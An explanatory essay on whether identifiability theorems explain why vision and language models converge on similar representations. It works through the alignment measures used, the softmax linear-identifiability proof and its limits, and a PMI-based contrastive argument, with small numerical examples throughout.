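# Do identifiability theorems explain why vision and language models learn similar representations?

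## What is claimed about vision and language models, and what is identifiability?

Neural networks that work with images or text turn each input into a vector, a list of numbers, before they produce any output. Researchers call both this vector and the function that computes it a representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT reported that separately trained vision and language models place matching images and captions in partly similar arrangements, and that the similarity grows as the models improve. They proposed that the models are heading towards one shared representation of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows.

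Other researchers have since looked for a mathematical explanation in identifiability theory, the part of statistics that studies when data can completely determine a model. Whether that explanation works depends on what the experiments measured and what the theorems prove.

### Comparing models that share no coordinates

The numbers inside a single vector mean little outside their own model. One model may use 768 of them per input and another 5,120, and nothing makes the third number in one correspond to the third number in the other. Similarities between inputs are easier to compare. For every pair of inputs, take the inner product of their two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results). The table of all these values is the kernel of the representation f:

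K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

In this literature, alignment measures how closely two models agree about which items are similar. In an invented example, a vision model sees photographs of an apple, an orange and a bus, and a language model that has only processed text reads captions naming them. The vision model gives the two fruits a similarity of 0.8, and either fruit and the bus 0.1. The language model gives 0.7 and 0.2 for the same pairs. The two sets of similarities follow nearly the same pattern, although the vectors they are computed from have no visible resemblance.

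The comparison works only because someone has paired each image with a caption, so that row 1 of both tables refers to the same thing. This is a simplification, because an image and its caption can contain different information. Huh and colleagues use an apple and an orange as examples on their project page, and add that the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green, while a photograph shows its color.

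### The hypothesis

According to Huh and colleagues, the representations of neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when the networks differ in modality (the kind of data, such as images, text or sound), training data and objective. By a statistical model of reality, they mean a representation of how probable the events behind the data are, alone and in combination. In their account, a camera produces images X of a world Z, people write texts Y about it, and a good enough learner recovers the statistics of Z from either X or Y.

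This combines two claims. The weaker is that capable models come to resemble each other. Huh and colleagues credit Bansal and others with naming this possibility the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. The stronger claim is that what the models share is a model of the world. Models could resemble each other for more mundane reasons, such as their builders all favouring similar methods, and Huh and colleagues list this among the limitations of their argument.

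### What the experiments found

Their first experiment compared only vision models, 78 in all. Of these, 17 were vision transformers of many sizes, trained with several methods. Another 60 were smaller convolutional networks trained by contrastive learning (pulling related images together and pushing unrelated ones apart) on a wide range of real and synthetic image collections. The last was a network with random weights. They graded the models on VTAB, a set of 19 image classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if a simple classifier on top of the model's representation reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks each had solved and measured alignment within each group on 1,000 photographs of places.

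Models that solved many tasks were more alike than models that solved few. However, most of the models in the pool are small networks, and many of these were trained on a collection that no other model in the pool used, so a low-scoring group probably mixes models with very different training images. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of competence from the effect of training data.

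The second experiment compared language models with vision models, and its result most needs explaining. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, then fed the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and the images to vision transformers. Some of the vision models had learned from category labels, some from filling in hidden patches of images, and some, such as Meta's DINOv2, from unlabelled images alone. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it aligned with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned better with the language models. CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions, scored higher than the rest. It is a useful reference point, but its alignment is not puzzling because its training included language.

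### The neighbour score

The measure behind both results is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each pair i, find the k images closest to image i according to the vision model, and the k captions closest to caption i according to the language model. Count how many pair numbers appear on both lists, divide by k, and average over all n pairs:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / k

Huh and colleagues used k = 10. As a small example, take four pairs from a larger collection. For a lighthouse, the ten nearest images and the ten nearest captions have two pair numbers in common, which gives 2/10 = 0.2. A violin has one in common (0.1), a football match three (0.3), and a portrait none (0). The average is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15.

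The real figure is close to that. In the cross-modal experiment, alignment rose with model quality but reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, so on average the two models share fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance level at k/n, which is about 0.0098 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Two unrelated models would therefore share roughly one neighbour for every ten items, and the measured overlap is about sixteen times that. The true margin is a little smaller, because Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score, which also raises the scores of unrelated models.

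Huh and colleagues left it open whether 0.16 is strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment with most of the difference still to explain. Newer models have not moved the number far:

| Pair of models, Wikipedia captions | Score |
|---|---|
| Best cross-modal score in the 2024 experiment | about 0.16 |
| DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B | 0.143 |
| DINOv2 and Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 |
| DINOv2 and a text encoder built for alignment | 0.184 |
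| Two vision models, or two language models | about 0.5 |

The DINOv3 score and the scores within one modality come from *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026). The other two recent scores come from *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026). The last row is perhaps the most helpful for judging the score of 0.16, because it shows that even two models of the same modality share only about half their neighbours. A perfect score is therefore not a realistic standard. Cross-modal pairs still fall far short of half, and later work disputes how much the trend means.

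A second common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues brought into the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). It subtracts the averages from each kernel table, treats the two tables as long vectors, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means the tables are the same up to a uniform rescaling, and 0 means they have no relation.

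Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They switched to comparing nearest neighbours because, they argued, the exact similarity between unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. This choice is reasonable, but it leaves the evidence weaker than the claim. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the idealised hypothesis is that models agree on all distances, and neighbour lists test only a small part of that.

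### Identifiability in statistics

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. The model is identifiable if two different settings never produce the same distribution. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, write the condition as

p_θ′ = p_θ* ⇒ θ′ = θ*

that is, equal distributions imply equal parameters. A coin that lands heads with probability θ satisfies it, because enough tosses reveal θ to any precision. Now consider a ticket machine that accepts a coin with probability a and, if it does, prints a ticket with probability b. An observer sees only whether a ticket comes out, which happens with probability a × b. The settings (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5) both give 0.4, and watching the machine for ever would not separate them. The product is identifiable, and the two factors are not.

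Like those two factors, the weights of a neural network can change without changing the result. In the simplest case, given by Roeder and colleagues, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all giving the same function.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many more of these symmetries, some of them continuous. With the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the network's output. The attention layers of a transformer, the design behind most language models, allow similar compensating changes to whole matrices. So even unlimited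 data could not determine a single setting of the weights, and if identifiability meant agreement on weights, it could not help explain why models learn similar representations.

Roeder and colleagues therefore ask about the function that the weights compute, since two networks with very different weights may still send every input to the same vector. But training may not determine even this function exactly, because the last layer can cancel a change in the representation. Suppose a network multiplies its representation f(x) by a matrix W to get its outputs. If we replace f(x) by A f(x), where A is any invertible matrix, and replace W by W A⁻¹, the two changes cancel and every output stays the same. A training objective that depends only on the outputs then has the same value for both versions.

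Identifiability theorems about representations concern population optima, which are models that minimise the training loss averaged over the entire data distribution, as if data and training were unlimited. There may be many such models, and a representation is identifiable up to a transformation if any two of them, f and f′, satisfy f = h ∘ f′ for some h of a specified kind. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition and allows a small error ε between the two sides.

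### Linear maps and rotations

How similar the two representations must be depends on which transformations the theorem allows. If h can be any invertible linear map, the property is called linear identifiability. Such a map preserves flat boundaries, so if one separates cats from dogs in one representation, a flat boundary also separates them in the other. But the map may stretch some directions and shrink others, which can change an item's nearest neighbour. Suppose three items are at the points (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 4). The first item is at distance 2 from the second and 3 from the third. Doubling every horizontal coordinate is an invertible linear map, and it changes these distances to 4 and 3, so the third item becomes the first item's nearest neighbour.

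Rotations, here including reflections, preserve all inner products and distances. Two representations that differ only by a rotation therefore have identical kernels, a CKA of 1 and a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 1. None of this is guaranteed when they differ by a general linear map, and their neighbour lists may then differ greatly. So even if all its conditions held, a linear identifiability theorem would not predict any particular value of the score that Huh and colleagues measured.

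Switching to a similarity score that is unaffected by linear maps doesn't work when the vectors have at least as many entries as there are items to compare. Kornblith and colleagues proved that, apart from degenerate cases, such a score is then the same for every representation. The Wikipedia test has 1,024 items, and the language models in the experiments of Herbst and colleagues have vectors of 1,536 to 5,120 entries. A linear match can therefore always be found on a test of that size, so finding one isn't evidence that the representations are similar. Kornblith and colleagues also argued that stretching itself matters, since networks that start from different random weights tend to agree on which directions are large.

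### Agreeing with each other, and being right

Nelson and colleagues separate two properties that are often both called identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that all optima of a training problem give the same representation up to a simple transformation, so the results of two training runs agree. Structural identifiability means that the learned representation recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, again up to a simple transformation. For photographs, these variables might be the type of object, its position and the lighting.

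In one of their examples, a curve generates some data, and several people fit a straight line to the data by least squares. With enough data they all arrive at the same line, so the line is statistically identifiable, even though none of them has found the curve. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because models that all recover the truth must agree with each other, but the reverse does not hold.

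This distinction matches the two claims in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models resemble each other and that they share a model of reality. Statistical identifiability could at most explain the first. Establishing the second requires something closer to structural identifiability, which needs assumptions about how the world produces images and text as well as about how the models learn.

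### The argument

Huh and colleagues suggested from the start that if standard training objectives have a globally best representation, larger models should come closer to it and hence to each other. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed identifiability theory as the way to make this reasoning precise, but conceded that most of the theory's results assume infinite data and training that has run to completion. Balestriero and LeCun have since given the most explicit version of the argument, proving that certain idealised image and text encoders must agree up to a rotation.

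Stripped of detail, the argument has three premises.

1. The vision model and the language model each reach a population optimum of their own training problem.
2. The two problems have the same optimum, once an image and its caption count as two views of one item.
3. That optimum is unique up to a transformation of a stated kind.

It follows that the two representations differ only by such a transformation. The argument is valid, but each premise needs examining separately. Nobody trains on unlimited data until the loss can fall no further. A language model learns to predict words and a vision model learns from pixels, so it is far from obvious that they share an optimum. Mathematicians have proved only the uniqueness premise, under conditions that vary with the training objective.

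## When does reaching the same optimum force two models to agree?

The clearest uniqueness theorem is about two models trained on the same inputs to predict the same labels. The labels may be image categories or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time). Roeder and colleagues proved, in a few lines of algebra, that if two such models make equal predictions, their representations must match up to an invertible linear map.

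### From equal probabilities to a linear map

These models have two parts. The representation f turns an input x into a vector of M numbers, and a second function g gives each label y a vector of the same length. In a language model, g is just a lookup table with one row per token. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the score of the label, and the softmax formula turns scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

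The sum runs over all labels, so the probabilities add up to 1. Roeder and colleagues show that the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT have this form. Ordinary image classifiers also have it, as does contrastive predictive coding, a method that learns from images by picking out the patch that belongs with a given patch.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y | x) over the data. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. So if two models can both represent the true probabilities, and both reach a population optimum, they give the same probabilities for every input. For models (f′, g′) and (f\*, g\*), this means p′ = p\*, which is the theorem's premise.

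Choose an input x and two labels, a and b. The models agree on both probabilities, so they agree on the ratio p(a | x) / p(b | x). Within each model, the denominator of the softmax formula is the same for both labels and cancels. Taking logarithms then leaves

(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g\*(a) − g\*(b))·f\*(x)

This is one linear equation, which isn't enough to determine a vector with M entries. So take M pairs of labels, write the differences between their g′ vectors as the columns of a matrix L′, and do the same with g\* to get L\*. The M equations together are

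L′ᵀ f′(x) = L\*ᵀ f\*(x)

If both matrices are invertible, it follows that

f′(x) = A f\*(x), where A = (L\* L′⁻¹)ᵀ

The matrix A contains only label vectors. It doesn't depend on x, so a single linear map connects the two representations at every input.

For example, let M = 2, and let the labels cat, dog and truck have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then the first entry of f(x) must equal log(p(dog)/p(cat)), and the second must equal log(p(truck)/p(cat)). If a model gives a photograph the probabilities 0.2 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.4 for truck, both ratios are 2, so f(x) must be (log 2, log 2), or about (0.69, 0.69). The probabilities and the label vectors together determine f(x), so two models that give the same probabilities can differ in f only if their label vectors differ.

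Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each label's score. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives a version of the theorem in which a shift may follow the linear map. A shift moves all the points together, so it doesn't change the distances between them.

### When there are too few labels

The proof relies on what Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, which requires M pairs of labels whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, where M is the number of entries in each vector. This takes at least M + 1 labels. Language models have plenty. The smallest GPT-2 model, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 entries. An image classifier with ten categories and vectors of 500 entries fails the condition.

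Without the truck in the example, two models can make the same predictions from different representations. The vectors for cat and dog, (0, 0) and (1, 0), both have a zero in second place, so the second entry of f(x) never affects a score. One model could store the photograph's brightness there and another could store random numbers, and their predictions would be identical. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) builds a general counterexample in the same way, by appending any extra information to a representation and letting the last layer ignore it. The predictions stay the same, but the extra entries can change which items are neighbours.

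*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem that requires neither the diversity condition nor vectors of equal length. Dropping the length requirement brings the theorem closer to practice, because developers choose different vector lengths for different models. The theorem applies to the projection of each model's vectors onto the directions that can affect its predictions. If two models give the same probabilities, these projections match up to an invertible linear map, while the rest of each vector can differ arbitrarily. But similarity scores use the whole vector, including the part that can differ.

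### A stretch that doesn't change the predictions

Even when the diversity condition holds, linear maps leave room for large differences. Take the three labels again, with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three photographs that the model places at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Now replace f by A f, where

A = diag(2, 0.5)

This doubles the first entry of every representation and halves the second. To compensate, we multiply the label vectors by the inverse transpose of A, which is diag(0.5, 2). They become (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 2). The inner products don't change. For example, the score for the second photograph and the dog label was 1 × 1 and is now 2 × 0.5.

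| Photograph | Position before | Position after | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Second | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Third | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0.75) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The change alters the distances between the photographs but not the probabilities in the last three columns. Before it, the first photograph was 1 away from the second and 1.5 away from the third, so the second was its nearest neighbour. Afterwards the distances are 2 and 0.75, so its nearest neighbour is the third.

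With k = 1, the mutual nearest-neighbour score between the two versions is 2/3, because the other two photographs keep their neighbours. The CKA between the versions is about 0.68. Both measures show only moderate similarity, even though the versions have identical predictions and loss. So the theorem alone doesn't predict shared neighbours.

If all these versions have the same loss, something else must determine which one a model learns. Shi and colleagues prove that the training procedure determines this in a simple linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input.

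Real networks trained twice with the same recipe seem to differ by much less than the theorem allows. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports an experiment with three training runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The vectors from different runs had an average correlation of only 0.005 when matched entry by entry, but 0.902 after a fitted rotation. The CKA between runs was 0.924. A rotation therefore accounts for most of the difference between runs.

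Nelson and colleagues found a similar, though less clean, result for two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model. For each of several kinds of map, they fitted the best one from one run's vectors to the other's and measured the average remaining error as a share of the diameter of the cloud of vectors. Reordering the entries left an error of 0.219. A rotation with uniform rescaling reduced it to 0.150, and a general linear map to 0.131, so allowing the extra stretching helped little. An error of 13% of the diameter is still not small for comparing neighbours, which are usually much closer together than that.

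These results support the hypothesis that models converge, but the theorem doesn't explain them, because it permits any amount of stretching and the networks show little.

### Layers before the last

The theorem applies only to the vector that enters the final inner product. Roeder and colleagues tested this on the four published sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and compared the models at the last layer and at three earlier layers using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds linear combinations of two sets of vectors that correlate as strongly as possible, and its average score is 1 if one set is a linear transformation of the other. The last layers correlated much more strongly than the earlier ones. This fits the theory, but the four models' vectors have different dimensions, so strictly only the later theorem of Marconato and colleagues covers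 them.

Inner layers matter here because Huh and colleagues searched all the layers of both models for the best match. A network's inner representations can change without changing its output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies this in deep linear networks, which only multiply by one matrix after another. In these networks, the next matrix can cancel any invertible linear change to an inner representation, just as the last layer can cancel a change in f. In nonlinear networks, the later layers could undo changes much more complicated than linear ones.

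Nelson and colleagues found a condition that rules most of this out. Split a network at some inner layer, so that f computes the inner representation and a second function, the decoder, turns it into the output. Suppose that training determines the output completely, and that the decoder is locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L. This means that for nearby points it stretches distances by at most a factor of 1 + L and shrinks them by at most the same factor. Then the inner representations of any two optima agree up to a rotation and a shift, with an error of at most

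ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ are constants that don't depend on the model.

The idea behind the result is that the two networks have the same outputs, and so the same distances between outputs. If neither decoder distorts distances much, the distances between the inner vectors must also be nearly equal in the two networks. A map that preserves all distances is a rotation, possibly with a shift. The agreement is exact when L = 0, but the bound loosens quickly as distortion grows. The square root is 0.14 at 1% distortion and 0.46 at 10%.

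This kind of theorem is more useful for explaining shared neighbours, because rotations preserve neighbour lists. Nelson and colleagues call its condition hard to test and name this as the main limitation of their work. They checked the prediction in small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, where they could control L. Pairs of autoencoders agreed more closely when their decoders distorted distances less. They also point out that common ways of stabilising training push networks towards preserving distances.

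But the condition looks doubtful for some networks. A good classifier gives nearly the same output for thousands of different photographs of cats. If an inner layer still separates these photographs, later layers must shrink the distances between them greatly, which makes L large.

### Models that only nearly reach the optimum

All of this assumes that the two models assign exactly equal probabilities. Marconato and colleagues explain why language models can't match the true probabilities exactly, even with unlimited training. A softmax model gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, but many sequences never occur in real text. The model can approach zero for those sequences but can't reach it. A model whose vectors have few dimensions may also be unable to represent the true distribution.

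So it matters whether models with nearly equal probabilities have nearly matching representations. The usual measure of closeness between probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the first. It is zero only if the two models' probabilities are equal. It is the natural measure here because a model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value by exactly the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model.

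Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee similar representations. In their construction, the first model's label vectors all have length ρ but point in different directions, and each input's representation lies near the direction of its correct label. The second model shuffles the labels among these directions and moves the inputs with them. Both models give the correct label the highest probability. As ρ grows, that probability approaches 1 in both models and their KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but the input representations do not move, and no linear map can match one model's arrangement to the other's. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between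 the two representations never rose above 0.001.

The reason is that unlikely labels hardly affect the KL divergence, whereas the proof of the theorem uses the ratios between the probabilities of all labels. Suppose one model gives a photograph the probabilities 0.998 for cat, 0.0015 for truck and 0.0005 for ship, and another model swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.001, but the log-ratio of truck to ship, which helps determine the photograph's position, is 1.1 in the first model and −1.1 in the second.

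Something like this can happen in real training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with representations of only two entries, so that they could plot them. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. This evidence is only suggestive, because the KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which is far from small, and there are few ways to arrange ten categories in a plane. Vectors with hundreds of entries might behave differently.

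The same paper defines a distance between predictions that does limit how dissimilar the representations can be. Roughly, it takes the log-probabilities that the two models give to a label, rescales them to a comparable spread, and measures how much the gap between them varies from input to input. It uses the label with the largest variation, and adds a matching comparison across labels for each input. Unlikely labels therefore count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each representation vector. For vectors of 768 entries, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065. Even the classifiers with two-entry representations were too far apart for the bound to be informative.

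In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced this with a simpler quantity, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' scores after centring. When it is small enough, the representations are close to linear transformations of each other. If both models give every label at least some minimum probability τ, the KL divergence bounds it too, but only weakly:

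(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front is at least 23 million, and even a KL divergence of one in a million would guarantee nothing useful.

The difference has practical consequences in another of the paper's experiments. The researchers trained a teacher network on pictures of birds to recognise 33 species and one visible attribute, such as crest colour. They then trained student networks to copy only the teacher's species predictions. Students that minimised the KL divergence named the species correctly 93% of the time, slightly better than the teacher's 91%. But a linear classifier correctly predicted the attribute from their representations only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and 3% for random guessing. For students that matched the teacher's scores instead, the classifier was correct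 72% to 75% of the time.

Two models can predict equally well and still represent their inputs very differently, though that doesn't mean they usually do. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of networks on image patches and found that the networks in each pair became more linearly similar with more data and with larger networks. Nielsen and colleagues also found that wider networks agreed more closely, in tests with artificial data. They suggest that the cause may lie partly outside the loss, for instance in the early phase of training. They add that if a low loss does reliably bring some similarity, it is probably not linear, and they note that Huh and colleagues found stronger alignment when comparing nearest neighbours than when using standard linear measures.

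### What equal probabilities presuppose

The premise p′ = p\* is modest in one respect, because the two models may have any architecture and any number of layers, as Nielsen and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper. A convolutional network and a transformer with the same inputs and labels both qualify.

But the premise is that p′(y | x) equals p\*(y | x), so both models must accept the same inputs, choose among the same labels, and arrive at the same conditional distribution. Two models trained on the same dataset may fail this requirement if their objectives differ, and two language models may fail it if they divide text into tokens differently. Marconato and colleagues restrict their theorem to models with the same vocabulary, and conjecture that it could extend to the tokens two vocabularies share.

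The equation can't be written down for a vision model and a language model, such as DINOv2 and a LLaMA model, both from the experiment of Huh and colleagues. DINOv2 accepts grids of pixels and LLaMA accepts strings of tokens, so no x is an input to both. There is no common y either, because LLaMA predicts the next token, while DINOv2 learned from images without labels. Researchers can pair each photograph with a caption to know which rows of the two kernels to compare, but this doesn't give the models a prediction in common.

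The theorem therefore does not apply to vision and language models, so they neither approximately satisfy it nor violate it. Nelson and colleagues note more generally that existing results need different assumptions about the data for different models, and so leave convergence between models largely unaddressed. An argument of this kind can cover images and text only if both models estimate the same quantity.

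## How was the argument extended from one task to images and text?

Huh and colleagues propose that a vision model and a language model could both estimate the same quantity, which is how often events in the world occur together. A model trained only on photographs or only on text can learn this from which photographs or sentences appear near each other. Only this part of their argument derives what the models would converge to, and they present the result as one candidate among several.

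### A world of three scenes

The derivation starts from a very simple world, a sequence of events z₁, …, z_T drawn from an unknown probability distribution. Each event is one of a discrete set of possibilities. An observation function turns events into pictures, sentences or other measurements. It is deterministic and one-to-one, so each event always produces the same picture, which no other event produces.

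Two observations co-occur if their events happen within a fixed window of time:

P_co(x_a, x_b) ∝ Σ P(X_t = x_a, X_t′ = x_b), summed over all t, t′ with |t − t′| ≤ T_window

The sum includes t = t′, so every event also co-occurs with itself. The order of the pair makes no difference.

Suppose the world contains only a red car, a blue car and a dog, and each makes up a third of all events. Two independent draws would then give any particular ordered pair with probability 1/9. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the actual probability with this chance level:

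PMI(a, b) = log [ P_co(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

It is positive for pairs that occur together more often than by chance and negative for pairs that do so less often. In this invented world, cars tend to appear near cars and dogs near dogs:

| Ordered pair | Probability | Ratio to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–red, or blue–blue | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| Red–blue, or blue–red | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
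| Either car with the dog, either way round | 1/30 | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| Dog–dog | 4/15 | 2.4 | 0.88 |

### What the contrastive learner learns

The learner receives pairs of pictures and has to classify each pair as positive or negative. Positive pairs come from P_co, and negative pairs are made by drawing two pictures independently. The learner applies a single encoder f to both pictures and uses the inner product f(a)·f(b) as its score.

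With the usual loss for this task, noise-contrastive estimation, the best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive. If a share p of all pairs are positive, Bayes' rule gives

log [ P(positive | a, b) / P(negative | a, b) ] = log [ p P_co(a, b) / ((1 − p) P(a) P(b)) ] = PMI(a, b) + log [ p / (1 − p) ]

With equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, for example, two red cars form 0.2 of the positives and 0.111 of the negatives. The odds are 1.8, and their logarithm is 0.59. So at the population optimum,

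f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

where c depends only on the mix of positives and negatives. The result has a precedent in language processing. Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, factors a table of PMI values with a constant shift, as *InfiniteWalk* (2020) recounts.

Many image models use a different loss, InfoNCE, which trains the learner to pick the true partner of a from a set of candidates. Adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change the choice, so the optimum is PMI(a, b) + c(a), where the offset c(a) could vary with a. But the inner product and the PMI are both symmetric in a and b, so c(a) must equal c(b) for every pair. The offset is therefore a single constant again, though this loss does not determine its value. InfoNCE also has a temperature, which multiplies the kernel by a constant.

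The offset has no effect on distances. The squared distance between two vectors is f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2 f(a)·f(b), so c appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. The separate probabilities P(a) and P(b) cancel too:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = log [ P_co(a, a) P_co(b, b) / P_co(a, b)² ]

For the two cars, this is log (0.2 × 0.2 / 0.1²) = log 4, or about 1.39. For either car and the dog, it is log (0.2 × 4/15 / (1/30)²) = log 48, or about 3.87. The distances are the square roots of these values, so the learner places the three scenes at the corners of a triangle with sides of about 1.18, 1.97 and 1.97.

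### From pictures to words

Now let a second learner read one sentence for every event. The sentence "a red car" appears exactly when the red car does, and so does the picture of the red car. Two sentences therefore fall within the same window exactly as often as the two corresponding pictures, and both tables of co-occurrence equal the table for the events themselves. Writing f_X for the image encoder and f_Y for the text encoder, we get

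f_X(x_a)·f_X(x_b) − c_X = PMI(z_a, z_b) = f_Y(y_a)·f_Y(y_b) − c_Y

The text model arrives at the same squared distances, 1.39 and 3.87, and neither model needs to be trained on the other's data. The distances would be the same even if the sentences were in an invented language, because only their co-occurrence matters.

If the two constants are equal, the kernels are equal, and the representations differ by a rotation. The length of any combination of image vectors, such as the red car's vector plus twice the dog's, depends only on inner products, so the same combination of text vectors has the same length. The map that sends each image vector to the text vector of the same event is therefore linear and preserves lengths, so it is a rotation. (If one model's vectors have more coordinates, the other's can be padded with zeros.) If the constants differ, the distances still agree, and the representations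 differ by a rotation plus a shift.

The shift can still affect the score Huh and colleagues measured, because they rescaled every vector to length one before looking for neighbours, and this rescaling depends on where the origin is.

Roeder and colleagues' theorem required models to share inputs x and labels y, but a vision model and a language model share neither. The extended argument instead relies on both models sharing the statistics of world events, which are neither an input nor an output of either model.

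The conclusion is also stronger, because the two representations must be related by a rotation rather than by any invertible linear map. This follows from using one encoder for both members of a pair. In Roeder and colleagues' setting the score is f(x)·g(y), and g can undo any stretching of f. When f encodes both members, any stretching changes the scores. The stronger conclusion therefore doesn't carry over to models such as CLIP, which have one encoder for images and another for text. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) proves that two such models with the same training distribution give every image–text pair the same score at the optimum, up to a constant. But the distances between images can still differ between the two models.

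### What each step assumes

The table lists the assumptions, the step that needs each one, and whether Huh and colleagues flagged it.

| Assumption | Where the argument uses it | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Events are discrete | Probabilities carry over unchanged from events to observations | Yes, with continuous worlds as a possible extension |
| Observation is one-to-one | The picture table and the sentence table both equal the event table | Yes, the proof "only strictly holds" in this case |
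| Both modalities cover the same events, with the same frequencies and window | The two tables equal each other | No, it is built into the set-up |
| The loss is contrastive, with one encoder | The inner product equals PMI plus a constant | Partly, since they claim the result only for certain learners |
| Vectors can represent the kernel | The optimum is attainable | Yes, with a condition they call "somewhat strict" |
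| Each model reaches its population optimum | The score equals the true log-odds | Yes, as "sufficient data and optimization" |

The assumption that the world is discrete probably matters least for extending the argument from pictures to words. In a continuous world, representing an event as a picture changes the probability densities, but the same factors appear in the numerator and denominator of the pointwise mutual information (PMI) and cancel. The assumption that observations correspond one-to-one with events is much harder to defend, since captions leave out most of what a photograph shows.

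The third assumption is that both learners observe the same sequence of events, so their statistics agree automatically. Real photographs and texts come from different sources, however, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) objects that the PMI table may differ between datasets and modalities.

Even lossless sentences, which identify their scenes perfectly, would not help in that case. Suppose writers rarely mention a red car and a blue car in the same passage, so that in text the red–blue probability falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and the red–red and blue–blue probabilities rise to 0.28. The squared distance between the cars becomes log 196, or 5.28. The squared distance from either car to the dog is log 67.2, or 4.21, so the red car's nearest neighbour in text is now the dog.

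Images and text can differ in how often things appear and still give the same distances, as long as the same things tend to appear together. For example, if dogs are three times as popular with photographers, the dog–dog entry grows ninefold and the car–dog entries threefold, before all the entries are rescaled to add up to 1. These factors cancel in the distance formula, so the squared distance from car to dog stays at log 48.

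### Whether vectors can hold the PMI table

The constant c cancels from the distances, but a suitable encoder exists only if c is large enough. In the three-scene world, the nine entries of the kernel add up to the squared length of f(red) + f(blue) + f(dog), which can't be negative. The nine PMI values add up to −2.98, so no encoder has the bare PMI table as its kernel. Adding a constant of at least 0.35 to every entry makes the table the kernel of some encoder.

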